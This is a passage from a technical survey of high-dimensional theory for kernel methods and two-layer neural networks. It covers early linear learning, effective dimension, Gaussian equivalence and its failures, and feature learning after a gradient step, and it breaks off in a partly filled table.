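Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues also consider targets drawn at random from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. An infinitely wide network with random weights is an example. If the covariance of the target's values is the kernel and the label noise has variance τ², the best predictor under squared error is kernel ridge regression with λ = τ². In the proportional limit this is equivalent to linear ridge regression, so no method can achieve lower expected squared error than a linear model with the right penalty. This holds even when inputs differ in length, because such targets depend on input length only through terms of order 1/√d.

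The linear model can be inaccurate even when no other model does better. One of their simulations draws targets from the kernel (q + 0.1)², where q = ⟨x,x′⟩/d, in 2000 dimensions, with noise of variance 0.1. At q = 1 the kernel equals 1.21, of which the linear term contributes 0.2 and the quadratic term 1. The linear model came very close to the optimal error, but that error cannot fall below about 84 per cent of the labels' mean square while n is proportional to d, because there are too few samples to determine the quadratic part.

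The result depends on the target being infinitely wide. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues cite earlier work in which nonlinear models can do much better than linear ones when the target has a fixed number of hidden neurons. They also give a counterexample with different inputs, drawn from two Gaussian clusters that each occupy only 200 of 2000 dimensions. The kernel model's error stayed close to the optimum, while the linear model's was higher. They conclude that theorists need richer models of data, and do not take the result as evidence that kernels or networks are useless in practice.

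### Linear learning in ordinary networks

Networks in practice usually have many more samples than input dimensions, and their kernels change during training, but they too seem to start by learning something linear. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained standard networks on two-class problems made from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on a synthetic problem with 100-dimensional Gaussian inputs. They measured how much of the network's information about the labels a linear classifier could explain.

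Until the network matched the linear classifier's performance, the linear classifier explained nearly all of what the network had learned. In one CIFAR-10 problem, the linear classifier accounted for 80 per cent of the network's information about the labels at that point. A random classifier with the same amount of information about the labels accounted for 31 per cent, so accuracy alone does not explain the overlap. Later in training, the network kept what it shared with the linear classifier, even after fitting all the training labels. Nakkiran and colleagues claim only that a linear classifier agrees with most of the network's early predictions, and stress that the network's decision boundary need not be linear at that stage.

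Hu and colleagues proved a stronger statement for two-layer networks under squared loss: early in training, the network's outputs nearly equal those of a specific linear model at every step. For training the first layer alone, they assume that

- the inputs are linear transformations of vectors with independent, light-tailed coordinates, and their covariance has bounded norm and trace d
- the labels are bounded
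- the activation has two bounded derivatives or is piecewise linear, like ReLU
- the network's output starts at zero, because its neurons come in pairs with opposite output signs
- n and N are both at least of order d^(1+α) for some fixed α between 0 and 1/4
- η is well below d.

The linear model has the features μ_1 x/√d and a small constant, and trains from zero with the same learning rate. The theorem says that the mean squared difference between the two models' outputs on the training data stays below a negative power of d for every step up to

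T = c d log d/η,

where c is a constant. A similar bound holds on new inputs if one caps each squared difference at 1, so the models can still disagree strongly on rare inputs.

Fitting the linear directions takes a training time of order d, and the extra factor of log d in T reduces their residuals to a negative power of d. If no direction of the input has very small variance, the linear model is therefore close to its optimum by step T. Memorisation takes a time of order n, which is larger than d by at least a factor of d^α, so it has barely begun by then.

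If only the second layer trains, the width needed depends on the activation's mean, μ_0. With μ_0 = 0, a width of order d^(1+α) is again enough. With μ_0 ≠ 0, Hu and colleagues need order d^(2+α), because the kernel then has an eigenvalue of order n. Each neuron's random contribution can be large along the corresponding eigenvector, and averaging over neurons has to bring the error below n/d, the size of the linear part. The learning rate must also stay well below 1, compared with d/log n when μ_0 = 0. The linear phase can therefore take more than d log d steps, whereas with μ_0 = 0 it could finish in a number of steps that grows only like a power of log d. When both layers train at the same rate, their theorem requires a width of order d^(2+α) for any μ_0.

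Because the neurons' average output varies with the input's length, training the second layer also adds a length-dependent feature to the linear model. This feature is nearly constant for Gaussian inputs, but it matters if the target depends on length.

### Why the network stays close to the linear model

The proof first shows that the tangent kernel starts close to the linear model's kernel. For the first layer, the operator norm of the error is at most of order n/d^(1+α), while that of the linear kernel is of order n/d. The identity term is within this error bound because n is at least of order d^(1+α). If the activation has a quadratic part, the centred squares again prevent a proof that bounds the Frobenius norm. In a simulation with erf, 10,000 samples and 20,000 neurons, the operator norm of the error fell like d^(−1.26) as d grew, faster than the linear kernel's 1/d, while its Frobenius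 norm fell only like d^(−0.72).

We still need to bound how far training moves the weights and the kernel. Suppose the tangent kernel stays within ε of the linear kernel as long as the weights stay within a distance R of their starting values. Since the residual's length is at most of order √n, each step adds at most order ηε/√n to the difference between the two models' predictions. The linear update does not amplify earlier differences, so after t steps the difference is at most of order ηtε/√n.

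The initial loss limits how far the weights can move. A gradient step of length ℓ lowers the loss by about ℓ²/η. Since the loss starts at no more than 1/2, the squared step lengths sum to at most order η. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights move a distance of at most order √(ηt) in t steps, or order √(d log d) by step T.

For a smooth activation, moving the first-layer weights this far changes the matrix of gradients by a relative amount of at most order √(ηt/N). At step T this is √(d log d/N), which vanishes if N is at least of order d^(1+α). A ReLU neuron's gradient changes only when the neuron switches on or off, and Hu and colleagues bound the share of neurons that switch at any training input by a multiple of (ηt/N)^(1/3), up to a smaller term. The proof covers only a limited training time, so it doesn't require a lower bound on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. This is one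 reason the required width is much smaller than in proofs that gradient descent fits all the labels.

The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For the first layer, the proof bounds the mean squared difference by d^(−α/4), where α is below 1/4. At d = 1000 the bound is no better than 0.65, and lowering it to 0.01 would take an input dimension of about 10^32. The evidence that networks of ordinary size behave like linear models therefore comes from experiments.

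### Experiments on the linear phase

Hu and colleagues trained a two-layer erf network of width 256 on 20,000 Gaussian inputs of dimension d = 50. The labels were the signs of the outputs of another erf network with five neurons. For the first 1,000 steps, the training and test losses of the network and its linear model were indistinguishable, and their outputs on individual test inputs agreed closely. The network kept improving after the linear model had stopped. The agreement was better for larger d. The width is about a tenth of d² = 2500, so the width condition for training both layers is probably stricter than necessary.

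Another experiment tested the length feature using the target ‖x‖/√d + max(⟨a,x⟩,0), where a is a fixed vector. The linear model with this feature tracked a ReLU network's test loss much better than one with a constant in its place.

For real data, they used the cats and horses in CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images reduced to 8 × 8 pixels in three colours, so d = 192. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network, each with four hidden layers, and split the test residual into the part that linear functions of the images could fit and the remainder. Both networks had almost the same test losses as the linear model for about 1,000 steps, then began to reduce the remainder. The agreement also held on MNIST and on full-size CIFAR-10 images, although the convolutional network diverged from the linear model sooner on the latter.

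The theory partly supports these deeper networks. The tangent kernel of a deep fully connected network at infinite width depends only on the inputs' lengths and inner products, so the same Taylor expansion should apply. For an infinitely wide network with one convolutional layer and erf activation, Hu and colleagues prove that the kernel is close to linear if each filter covers somewhat more than √d inputs. All the image experiments used small learning rates, about a hundredth of the inverse norm of the kernel. Much larger steps can change the first layer's features early in training.

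### What happens after the linear phase

In the proportional limit with a fixed kernel, the model's predictions at new inputs remain linear however long training lasts. The theorem of Hu and colleagues does not guarantee this later in training.

The kernel can change during training, and the bound on its drift grows like √(ηt/N), so it guarantees a nearly fixed kernel only while ηt is well below N. If N is much larger than d log d but smaller than n, this guarantee covers the linear phase but ends before the network can memorise the labels. After the guarantee ends, the first layer may learn features.

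The sample size n can also be much larger than d, and when n exceeds d², even a fixed kernel can learn some nonlinear functions. The 50-dimensional experiment uses 20,000 samples, far more than the 1,275 coefficients of a quadratic form. The network's progress after step 1,000 could therefore come from changing features, from slower directions of the original kernel, or from both. Training the linearised network on the same data would separate these two causes.

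### Newer architectures

In *Early learning in large residual networks*, Narovlansky and Hanin (2026) calculate that early learning is linear even in networks whose tangent kernel changes during training. They study deep networks in which each layer adds a small correction to the previous one. The kernel changes even at infinite width because the networks have the mean-field output scale. Width and depth go to infinity first, then the number of samples, and finally the input dimension, so a shortage of samples cannot explain the early linear learning.

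To leading order in the learning rate, the network's output after one step is the same as with a frozen kernel. The output after two steps also matches, because the last layer's random weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, which cancels the first correction. At the third step, the output departs from the frozen-kernel prediction and is no longer linear in the labels. But it is still nearly linear in the input x when the input dimension d is large, because terms with higher powers of x are scaled by higher powers of 1/d. In simulations, a direct measure of the output's curvature shrank as d grew.

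Even the linear part shrinks as d grows unless the set-up changes. Narovlansky and Hanin recommend an activation with μ_0 = 0 and an output multiplied by √d. The kernel analysis suggests that this works because multiplying the output by √d multiplies the kernel by d, which reduces the time for linear learning from order d to order one. Without μ_0 = 0, the constant direction would then become unstable. Narovlansky and Hanin's explicit formulas cover only three steps, and they conjecture that the same structure persists after that. The calculation therefore supports the idea that learning starts out linear, but leaves open whether nonlinear learning occurs later.

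Linear attention, a simplified form of the transformer's attention mechanism, has a related limit that does not depend on training time. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* that it extracts only the linear Hermite part of a single-index target, while the rest acts as noise.

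## Data and sample sizes for which the linear form fails

In the proportional limit, a fixed kernel learns only linear functions, however long training lasts. Different data or a larger sample can let it learn nonlinear ones. The linear form relies on inputs that have nearly equal lengths and are nearly orthogonal to one another, and on weight vectors spread evenly over all directions. It also requires the numbers of samples and neurons to be far below d².

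### Lengths and angles

El Karoui ended the original paper on kernel matrices with a warning about its assumptions. If the inputs are linear transformations of vectors with independent coordinates, the squared lengths ‖x_i‖²/d all approach the same constant, and the inner products ⟨x_i,x_j⟩/d between different inputs all approach zero. These models therefore always place the data near a sphere, with almost every pair of points nearly at right angles, even though they look flexible. El Karoui advises plotting histograms of both quantities before applying the theory. For isotropic Gaussian inputs in 1000 dimensions, the standard deviations would be about 0.045 and 0.03, respectively. If either histogram is much wider, random matrix theory is unlikely to help.

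Nonlinear dependence between coordinates does not by itself make the linear form fail. In a second theorem, El Karoui drops the assumption of independent coordinates and requires only that any slowly varying function of the input stays close to its median. This covers Gaussian vectors whose coordinates have each been transformed to a uniform distribution, and points sampled from certain curved surfaces. The kernel matrix still has the same limiting eigenvalue distribution as the linear form, but the theorem no longer shows that the two are close in operator norm.

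Unequal lengths are more serious. In so-called elliptical data, each input is a vector of the usual kind multiplied by its own random factor r_i, which changes its length but not its direction. ReLU shows what then replaces the linear form. Because ReLU satisfies σ(rz) = rσ(z) for positive r, the whole kernel scales with the two lengths. If the r_i stay between fixed positive bounds and r is the vector of these factors, the expected kernel matrix is

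K ≈ (μ_0² + μ_2²/d) rrᵀ + μ_1² XXᵀ/d + μ_*² diag(r_1², …, r_n²).

When inputs differ in length, the identity term in K becomes a diagonal matrix with unequal entries. Interpolation with K is then a weighted ridge regression in which the squared error on sample i has weight 1/r_i², so an input twice as long gets a quarter of the weight. The constant term also becomes a multiple of the input's length, so the prediction at a new input x is a linear function of x plus a multiple of ‖x‖. A linear model on the raw inputs cannot represent the ‖x‖ term.

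### Heavy tails

The multivariate t distribution is a heavy-tailed example of elliptical data, since a single random factor multiplies all the coordinates. When the coordinates are independent and heavy-tailed, a single large entry can instead dominate an input's length. With only three finite moments and n = d = 1000, the largest entry of X could be around 100, which would make the squared length of the input containing it about ten times the usual value. El Karoui's operator-norm theorem rules out this problem by requiring slightly more than four moments.

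The approximation for U fails when the weights are heavy-tailed, even if the inputs are Gaussian. The series U_ij = Σ μ_k²⟨w_i,w_j⟩^k is still exact for weight vectors scaled to length one, but the overlaps ⟨w_i,w_j⟩ are no longer all small. If the weights have infinite variance before scaling, the largest coordinate of each w_i accounts for a share of its squared length that does not vanish as d grows. About N/d other neurons have their largest coordinate in the same position, and their overlaps with w_i are of order one. The squares and higher powers of these overlaps do not vanish, so the nonlinear part of the activation no longer reduces to a multiple of the identity.

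In the most extreme case, each weight vector has a single non-zero coordinate, and the network can fit sums of nonlinear functions of one coordinate each. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021) used such a network in *Linearized Two-Layers Neural Networks in High Dimension* to show that a good two-layer network exists for the target Σ(x_i³ − 3x_i). They gave each neuron one randomly chosen coordinate with a Gaussian weight, then fitted only the output weights. In 30 and 50 dimensions, the test error fell well below that of a constant prediction. By their theory, a network with weight directions spread evenly over the sphere can't achieve this until N is close to d³. They chose weights along the axes using knowledge of the target, so the experiment doesn't show that heavy-tailed weights help in general. The same weights would lose their advantage on a target that depended on a rotated set of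 coordinates.

### Signals, noise and clusters

Much real data has a few strong directions of variation and a lot of noise. El Karoui (2010), in *On Information Plus Noise Kernel Random Matrices*, models each input as a signal plus an independent noise vector. The signal might lie on a three-dimensional sphere and the noise in 100 dimensions, with the two comparable in length. The noise is nearly orthogonal to the signals and to the noise in other samples, so the inner product of two inputs is close to the inner product of their signals, which can take any value in a wide range.

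The kernel matrix with entries f(⟨x_i,x_j⟩)/n then approaches the one computed from the signals alone, in Frobenius norm and so also in operator norm, and does not linearise. Kernel principal component analysis, which computes the leading eigenvectors of a kernel matrix, therefore finds nonlinear structure as intended when the signal is low-dimensional, whereas under El Karoui's original assumptions it amounts to ordinary linear principal component analysis. Because of the division by n, the result covers only eigenvalues that are of order n before the division. The linear and identity terms from the noise are too small to appear at this scale.

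Noise affects kernels that depend on distance differently from inner-product kernels. If the noise vectors all have squared length near ν, they add about 2ν to the squared distance z between any two inputs, so a kernel f(z) effectively becomes f(z + 2ν). For the Gaussian kernel exp(−s‖x − x′‖²), this shift only multiplies the off-diagonal entries by exp(−2νs). The leading eigenvectors stay the same, but their eigenvalues shrink, for example to 37 per cent of their original size when ν = 1 and s = 1/2. If the noise lengths vary between samples, each row and column of the Gaussian kernel matrix is multiplied by its own factor, and the eigenvectors change too. Inner-product kernels are robust to such variation as long as the longest noise vectors do not grow too fast.

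Clusters are a simple case of a low-dimensional signal. Suppose the inputs have length √d and form four equal clusters centred at m, −m, m′ and −m′, where m and m′ are orthogonal and each has squared length sd. The target is 1 for the clusters at ±m and −1 for those at ±m′, so no linear function of the input correlates with it. But ⟨x_i,x_j⟩²/d² is about s² when both inputs come from the clusters at ±m or both from those at ±m′, and near zero otherwise. The quadratic part of the kernel matrix therefore has the vector of labels as an approximate eigenvector, with eigenvalue μ_2² s² n/2.

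With ReLU, n = 1000 and s = 0.5, this eigenvalue is about 10, compared with an identity coefficient of 0.09, so the model learns the target easily. At s = 0.05 the eigenvalue is still 0.1. If the centres keep a fixed length as d grows, s falls like 1/d, the eigenvalue vanishes in the proportional limit, and the linear form is valid again even though the data are still clustered.

Clusters can also invalidate the Gaussian replacement, which is a separate issue from whether the linear form holds. Wen and colleagues cite work on inputs drawn from several Gaussian clusters, where a single Gaussian with the same covariance gives the wrong test error if the target correlates with the data or the clusters have different covariances. The natural fix is a mixture with one Gaussian per cluster, which predicts the error correctly in many cases but not all. In one model they cite, squared loss produces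 a classifier statistically indistinguishable from one trained on the matching Gaussian mixture, but its error on the true data differs from the mixture's prediction.

### Effective dimension

Between a fixed-dimensional signal and fully isotropic data lies a range of intermediate cases, which Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, describe with a single number. In their model, d_0 of the d directions carry the signal and have variance r² per coordinate, with r > 1, while the remaining directions have variance one. The target depends only on the signal directions. The effective dimension is

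d_eff = max(d_0, d/r²).

Up to a factor of two, this is the input's total variance divided by its largest variance in any direction. The same ratio determines the error bound that Kaushik and co-authors proved for El Karoui's approximation.

For kernel ridge regression with a smooth inner-product kernel, Ghorbani and colleagues prove that learning polynomials of degree ℓ takes slightly more than d_eff^ℓ samples, rather than d^ℓ, if the kernel has non-zero Taylor coefficients up to that degree. With d = 1024 and d_0 = 16 signal directions, equal variance in all directions gives d_eff = 1024, and a quadratic target needs on the order of a million samples. If the signal directions have 8 times the variance of the others, d_eff falls to 128 and the requirement to about 16,000. At 64 times the variance, d_eff reaches its minimum of 16 and a few hundred samples are enough, so the kernel does as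 well as one restricted to the 16 signal directions.

The simulations used these dimensions and a fourth-degree target with no linear part. The test error of the tangent kernel varied greatly with r. The error curves for different r nearly coincided when plotted against log n/log d_eff, and the error reached that of the best degree-ℓ polynomial roughly where this ratio equalled ℓ.

Even with unlimited data, the random features model needs more than d_eff^ℓ neurons to represent degree-ℓ polynomials. A model linear in the first-layer weights needs only about d_eff^(ℓ−1) neurons, but each has d parameters.

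Results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of clothing, suggest that real images have a low effective dimension. Each image has 784 pixels, and 60,000 is well below 784² (about 615,000), so a kernel could learn little beyond a linear function if the pixels were isotropic. But in experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, kernel methods and a quadratic fit clearly beat the linear fit and were about as accurate as a trained two-layer network.

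They then added noise to the fine detail of the images, in both training and test sets, which made the inputs more isotropic without hiding the shapes. The kernels' accuracy dropped quickly, as the theory predicts. In another test, replacing the coarse structure of the images with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance left the geometry of the inputs almost unchanged but forced the models to classify from fine detail. The kernels again lost accuracy much faster than the trained networks, on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. A kernel thus benefits from a few dominant directions in the inputs only if the target depends on those directions.

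Despite these departures from the isotropic model, many numerical studies found that Gaussian surrogate models predicted errors remarkably accurately on real datasets and even for the features of trained networks, according to Wen and colleagues. This is possible because the Gaussian replacement does not depend on the linear form. Researchers can estimate the features' covariance directly from real data and give the surrogate that covariance. With squared loss, the test error of any fixed set of output weights depends only on means and covariances, which the surrogate matches by construction. Accurate Gaussian predictions are therefore not evidence that a kernel has learned only a linear function.

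### Learning one degree at a time

With isotropic data, a larger sample also lets the model learn nonlinear functions. For inputs uniform on a sphere, Ghorbani and colleagues proved that if n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and not too close to either end, kernel ridge regression learns only the part of the target with polynomial degree at most ℓ. The random features model learns the same part when data are unlimited and the number of neurons lies in that range. The result applies to each individual target, not only to the worst one in some class, and no other method based on a rotationally invariant kernel can do better.

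Such kernels include the tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth. For the target x_1³ − 3x_1, none of these kernels predicts better than a constant until n is close to d³, even though the target depends on only one coordinate.

A cubic polynomial in 100 variables has 100 linear coefficients, 5,050 quadratic ones and 171,700 cubic ones. A sample of 20,000 is therefore large enough to determine the linear and quadratic parts of a function but far too small to determine the cubic part.

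An approximate calculation shows how the kernel arrives at the same thresholds. As before, the random features kernel has eigenvalue e_k = μ_k²/B_k at degree k, where B_k is the number of coefficients. Extending the effective-penalty equation from linear functions to all degrees gives

n = Σ_k B_k e_k/(e_k + κ),

where κ is now the effective penalty for the whole kernel. The interpolant shrinks a coefficient of degree k to a fraction s_k = e_k/(e_k + κ) of its true value on average. If n lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the degrees up to ℓ contribute far less than n to the sum, and each higher degree contributes about μ_k²/κ. Hence κ ≈ (μ_{ℓ+1}² + μ_{ℓ+2}² + …)/n. The fraction s_k is then close to one when n is much larger than B_k and close to zero when n is much smaller.

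The equation involves only n and the eigenvalues, so it doesn't assume any relation between sample size and dimension. When n is proportional to d, it reduces to the earlier equation for λ_*, with κ = μ_1²λ_*/d. With T = Σ B_k s_k², the test error for a noiseless degree-k target of unit variance is (1 − s_k)²/(1 − T/n). The table gives this error for an infinitely wide ReLU random features model with d = 100 and no added penalty. Predicting zero would give an error of 1.

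| Samples | Linear target | Quadratic target | Cubic target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| 5,050 | below 0.001 | 0.20 | 1.93 |
| 10,000 | below 0.001 | 0.02 | 1.68 |
| 100,000 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 1.06 |

At n = 100 the quadratic target acts purely as noise, and by n = 10,000 the model has learned nearly all of it. The cubic target adds the most error near n = 5,050, when there are about as many samples as quadratic coefficients. Noise causes the same kind of peak near n = d in linear regression. A ReLU network never learns the cubic target, because ReLU's cubic coefficient μ_3 is zero. The degree-by-degree rule holds only for activations without zero coefficients like this one.

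Ghorbani and colleagues simulated networks with a shifted ReLU, max(z − 0.5, 0). In up to 100 input dimensions, random features did no better than a constant prediction on a target that adds the squares of half the coordinates and subtracts the squares of the other half. A model linear in the first-layer weights learned this target but failed on the cubic target Σ(x_i³ − 3x_i). With unlimited data and a number of neurons N between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), such a model can fit polynomials up to degree ℓ + 1, because each neuron multiplies σ′(⟨w_i,x⟩) by another linear function of x.

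In practice both n and N are finite. For this case, Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured in their work on effective dimension that the test error is the larger of the error from having too few neurons and the error from having too few samples. A million samples would not help a random features model with only 1000 neurons learn a quadratic function in 100 dimensions. Wen and colleagues cite later work that proves Gaussian equivalence for ridge regression when n and N grow like any two powers of d.

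### The tangent kernel with as many samples as parameters

The linear form of the tangent kernel's first-layer part fails when N is still proportional to d but n grows like Nd, the number of first-layer weights. At this scale, the linearised network can only just fit arbitrary labels. Benigni and Paquette find what replaces the linear form in this case.

Split the derivative of the activation into its mean, its linear part and the rest:

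σ′(z) = μ_1 + √2 μ_2 z + ψ(z).

The mean of σ′ produces the same linear term as before, μ_1² XXᵀ/d, but now only d of its n eigenvalues are non-zero. These eigenvalues are large, of order n/d, but too few to affect the eigenvalue distribution. The second-layer matrix K_N has rank at most N, which is also negligible compared with n. The bulk of the spectrum therefore comes from the other two parts of σ′, which together gave the coefficient of the identity in the proportional limit.

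Suppose that all output weights are 1 or −1 and that N ≤ d. Benigni and Paquette's result then has a concrete form. The limiting spectrum is that of a kernel matrix built from n random feature vectors in Nd dimensions whose covariance has eigenvalues

2μ_2² χ + E[ψ(G)²].

Here χ varies with direction. Let s and s′ be two independent draws from the eigenvalue distribution of WWᵀ. Then χ is distributed like s + s′ in a fraction N/(2d) of the directions, is distributed like s in a fraction 1 − N/d, and is zero in the remaining fraction N/(2d).

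The zeros come from weight changes that leave the quadratic part of the output unchanged. If training moves each w_i by a small δ_i, the linear part of σ′ changes the output by a multiple of xᵀAx, where A = Σ a_i δ_i w_iᵀ. Only the symmetric part of A affects this quadratic form. When N = d, every square matrix A is possible, and about half of the dimensions of the space of weight changes correspond to antisymmetric A, for which xᵀAx = 0. The nonlinearity ψ contributes equally in every direction, so its contribution to the covariance is still a multiple of the identity.

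One of the simulated activations, min(z,0)²/2, has derivative σ′(z) = min(z,0). Its identity coefficient is 0.34 in the proportional limit. When n is of order Nd, the quadratic structure accounts for 0.25 of that, and the other 0.09 remains as noise. The theorem requires Gaussian weights and an activation whose derivative has no jumps, which excludes ReLU. It describes only the eigenvalue distribution, so it doesn't give the test error.

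### Where Gaussian equivalence breaks down

If N and n both grow like d², the quadratic term of the feature covariance has to stay. Wen and colleagues show that, up to an error that vanishes in operator norm,

U = c_0 11ᵀ + c_1 WWᵀ + μ_2² (WWᵀ)^∘2 + (μ_3² + μ_4² + …) I,

where c_0 = μ_0² + 3μ_4²/d² and c_1 = μ_1² + 3μ_3²/d. The small corrections matter because 11ᵀ and WWᵀ now have norms of order d² and d. This formula suggests an obvious extension of Gaussian equivalence, in which an independent standard Gaussian variable replaces every Hermite polynomial of the input, in both the features and the target. Wen and colleagues prove that this extension can give the wrong errors, even though it matches all means and covariances.

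A model that learns part of a quadratic target can have a non-Gaussian output even when d is large. Any centred quadratic function of x can be written as (xᵀBx − tr B)/√2 for a symmetric matrix B. For the single-index target h_2(⟨u,x⟩), B = uuᵀ. Ridge regression on all quadratic functions recovers αuuᵀ, with α between 0 and 1, plus an error matrix of small operator norm. The error matrix spreads its contribution over many directions, so its effect on the output is nearly Gaussian. But the learned part, α(G² − 1)/√2 with G = ⟨u,x⟩, is a shifted and rescaled chi-squared variable however large d becomes. In the proportional limit, the model learns none of the quadratic target, so α tends to zero and this non-Gaussian term vanishes.

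A Gaussian surrogate with the same variance is positive half the time, whereas G² − 1 is positive 32 per cent of the time. Squared error is the same for both because it depends only on means and covariances, but the share of misclassified inputs differs. A training loss other than the squared loss also depends on the full distribution of the outputs, so it leads to a different fitted model.

If the target is a quadratic form with random coefficients, its matrix B has no dominant direction and the Gaussian surrogate is accurate. The fourth moment distinguishes this target from h_2(⟨u,x⟩). By a theorem of Nualart and Peccati, a sequence of polynomials of fixed Hermite degree and unit variance approaches a Gaussian exactly when its fourth moment approaches 3. The fourth moment of h_2(⟨u,x⟩) is 15 in every dimension, while that of a quadratic form with 50 eigenvalues of equal size is 3.24.

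Wen and colleagues simulated these two kinds of target with d = 50, n = 1250, ReLU and a small ridge penalty. The single-index target was 1 + 2h_2(⟨u,x⟩) + h_3(⟨u,x⟩), and the other had random quadratic and cubic parts of the same size. The Gaussian surrogate therefore makes identical predictions for both. They trained with squared or hinge loss and tested with squared error or the misclassification rate. The surrogate's predictions matched the simulations in all four combinations for the random target, but for the single-index target they matched only when training used squared loss and testing used squared error.

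Another simulation used σ(z) = z², n = 2500 and N = 1250. The histogram of the fitted model's outputs on test data was close to Gaussian for the random target and clearly non-Gaussian for the single-index target.

**The conditional Gaussian model.** The repair is to keep the direction u exact and replace everything else with Gaussian variables. With G = ⟨u,x⟩ again, the features become

z = μ_0 1 + μ_1 r_1 G + μ_2 r_2 h_2(G) + an independent Gaussian vector,

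where r_1 has entries ⟨w_j,u⟩ and r_2 has entries ⟨w_j,u⟩². The Gaussian vector has the covariance of the remaining linear, quadratic and higher-degree parts. Products of G with other coordinates also depend on G, but the fitted model puts a vanishing share of its output on them, so treating them as independent does no harm. The only non-Gaussian addition is the single variable h_2(G). If the target depends on s directions, there are s(s+1)/2 such variables, which is still a small number beside d² Gaussian ones. Standard tools for Gaussian models therefore continue to work, and the corrected predictions agreed with all the simulations.

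Wen and colleagues prove that the conditional model gives the right training error for Gaussian inputs, a ridge penalty and smooth convex losses. The proof swaps samples one at a time, as Hu and Lu did, and makes two passes. The first replaces only the parts of degree three and higher. The second is harder because the features have one direction with variance of order d² and d further directions with large variance, and a small error along any of these could dominate the loss.

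The theorem assumes that the activation is a polynomial whose linear coefficient μ_1 shrinks slowly as d grows. It does not cover the ReLU simulations or fitting without a penalty. The test error result also requires the loss to have enough curvature and the Gaussian part of the problem to have a well-defined limit.

The correction is large enough to matter in practice for classification. With d = 50 and n = 1125, Wen and colleagues measured the smallest width N at which the network classifies every training label correctly. For completely random labels, this threshold is N = n/2. For labels generated from a single-index target, it depends on how strongly the target determines the labels. The conditional model predicted the threshold closely over a range of label noise, while the purely Gaussian model predicted it incorrectly.

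## What changes when the first layer is trained

A network with random first-layer weights and isotropic inputs of dimension d needs on the order of d² samples to learn a quadratic function. Training the first layer can reduce this to order d, sometimes after a single gradient step. The reduction depends largely on how far the step moves the weights.

### The first gradient step

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, studied a simple two-stage procedure. One gradient step changes the first layer while the output weights keep their random values, and ridge regression on fresh data then fits the output weights. The network again outputs Σ a_i σ(⟨w_i,x⟩)/√N, with isotropic Gaussian inputs and an activation that has μ_0 = 0 and μ_1 ≠ 0. The initial a_i are Gaussian with variance 1/N, which makes the initial output negligible next to the labels.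 For the squared loss, the step moves each neuron to

w_i + η a_i (1/n) Σ_t y_t σ′(⟨w_i,x_t⟩) x_t,

where the learning rate η absorbs a factor √N.

Replacing σ′ with its average, μ_1, makes the change in w_i equal to ημ_1 a_i β̂, where β̂ = Xᵀy/n. Every neuron then moves along β̂ by a distance proportional to its output weight. The weight matrix changes by ημ_1 aβ̂ᵀ, which has rank one and norm of order η.

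The error from this replacement is (η/n) D_a R D_y X, where R has entries σ′(⟨w_i,x_t⟩) − μ_1, and D_a and D_y are diagonal matrices of output weights and labels. Up to logarithmic factors, the operator norms are of order √N for R and X, 1/√N for D_a, and 1 for D_y. The error is therefore of order η/√N, which is smaller than the rank-one part by a factor of √N.

The vector β̂ is a noisy estimate of β, where ⟨β,x⟩ is the linear part of the target. As before, F² is the variance of the target's nonlinear part and τ² that of the label noise. For labels with mean zero, the cosine of the angle between β̂ and β tends to

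‖β‖ / √(‖β‖² + (d/n)(‖β‖² + F² + τ²)).

For the noiseless target x_1 + (x_1² − 1)/2, the cosine is 0.63 when n = d and 0.93 when n = 10d. The nonlinear part of the target only adds noise to β̂. If the target has no linear part, β̂ is pure noise and the cosine tends to zero.

For a fixed η, the rank-one matrix is visible in the spectrum of the weights only if it is strong enough. Ba and colleagues prove that a singular value separates from the bulk when θ = ημ_1‖β̂‖ exceeds (N/d)^(1/4). For tanh, N = d, n = 4d and a noiseless linear target of unit variance, the threshold is η ≈ 1.5. At η = 2 the top singular value is 2.09, just above the bulk edge at 2, and its singular vector has a cosine of 0.60 with β. At η = 4 these numbers rise to 3.08 and 0.83. Noise in β̂ prevents the cosine from exceeding 0.89, however large the step.

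### Steps of fixed size

If the learning rate η stays fixed as the network grows, training changes the features, but the fitted model still behaves like a linear one. For odd activations and single-index targets, Ba and colleagues prove that Gaussian equivalence holds after any fixed number of gradient steps, with the trained weights in place of the random ones. The test error therefore can't fall below F².

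Training moves each neuron's weight vector a distance of order 1/√N, which changes the inner product of two weight vectors by order 1/N. These inner products are of order 1/√d before training, so the weight vectors stay nearly orthogonal.

Ba and colleagues prove that one gradient step still lowers the limiting test error for every ratio of samples, neurons and dimensions, if η, μ_1 and β are all non-zero. With many samples per dimension, the improvement grows with η. The improvement disappears as N/d tends to infinity. In simulations with ReLU, which the theorem does not cover, the Gaussian model also predicted the errors over 50 small steps in 512 dimensions.

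### Steps that grow with the width

Larger steps add nonlinear features one degree at a time. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) works out when each degree appears for a step size η of order N^α, with α between 0 and 1/2.

Write t = ⟨β̂,x⟩. The step shifts the input of neuron i by s_i = ημ_1 a_i t. Averaged over the neuron's random initial direction, its output becomes

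E[σ(G + s_i)] = Σ_k μ_k s_i^k/√k!,

where G is a standard Gaussian. The k-th term adds a rank-one matrix to the feature matrix. Its columns are multiples of the vector with entries t^k, one for each sample, and its rows are multiples of the vector with entries a_i^k. The first vector has length of order √n. The second has length of order N^((1−k)/2), because each a_i is about 1/√N. Including the factor η^k, the norm of the k-th term is of order

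√n · N^(kα − (k−1)/2).

The initial feature matrix has norm of order √n, and the k-th term has a larger norm once α exceeds (k−1)/(2k). The series for U gives the same thresholds, since its k-th term gains a rank-one matrix with norm of order N^(2kα + 1 − k), which grows with N only when α exceeds (k−1)/(2k).

| Feature added | Threshold for α | N^α for N = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
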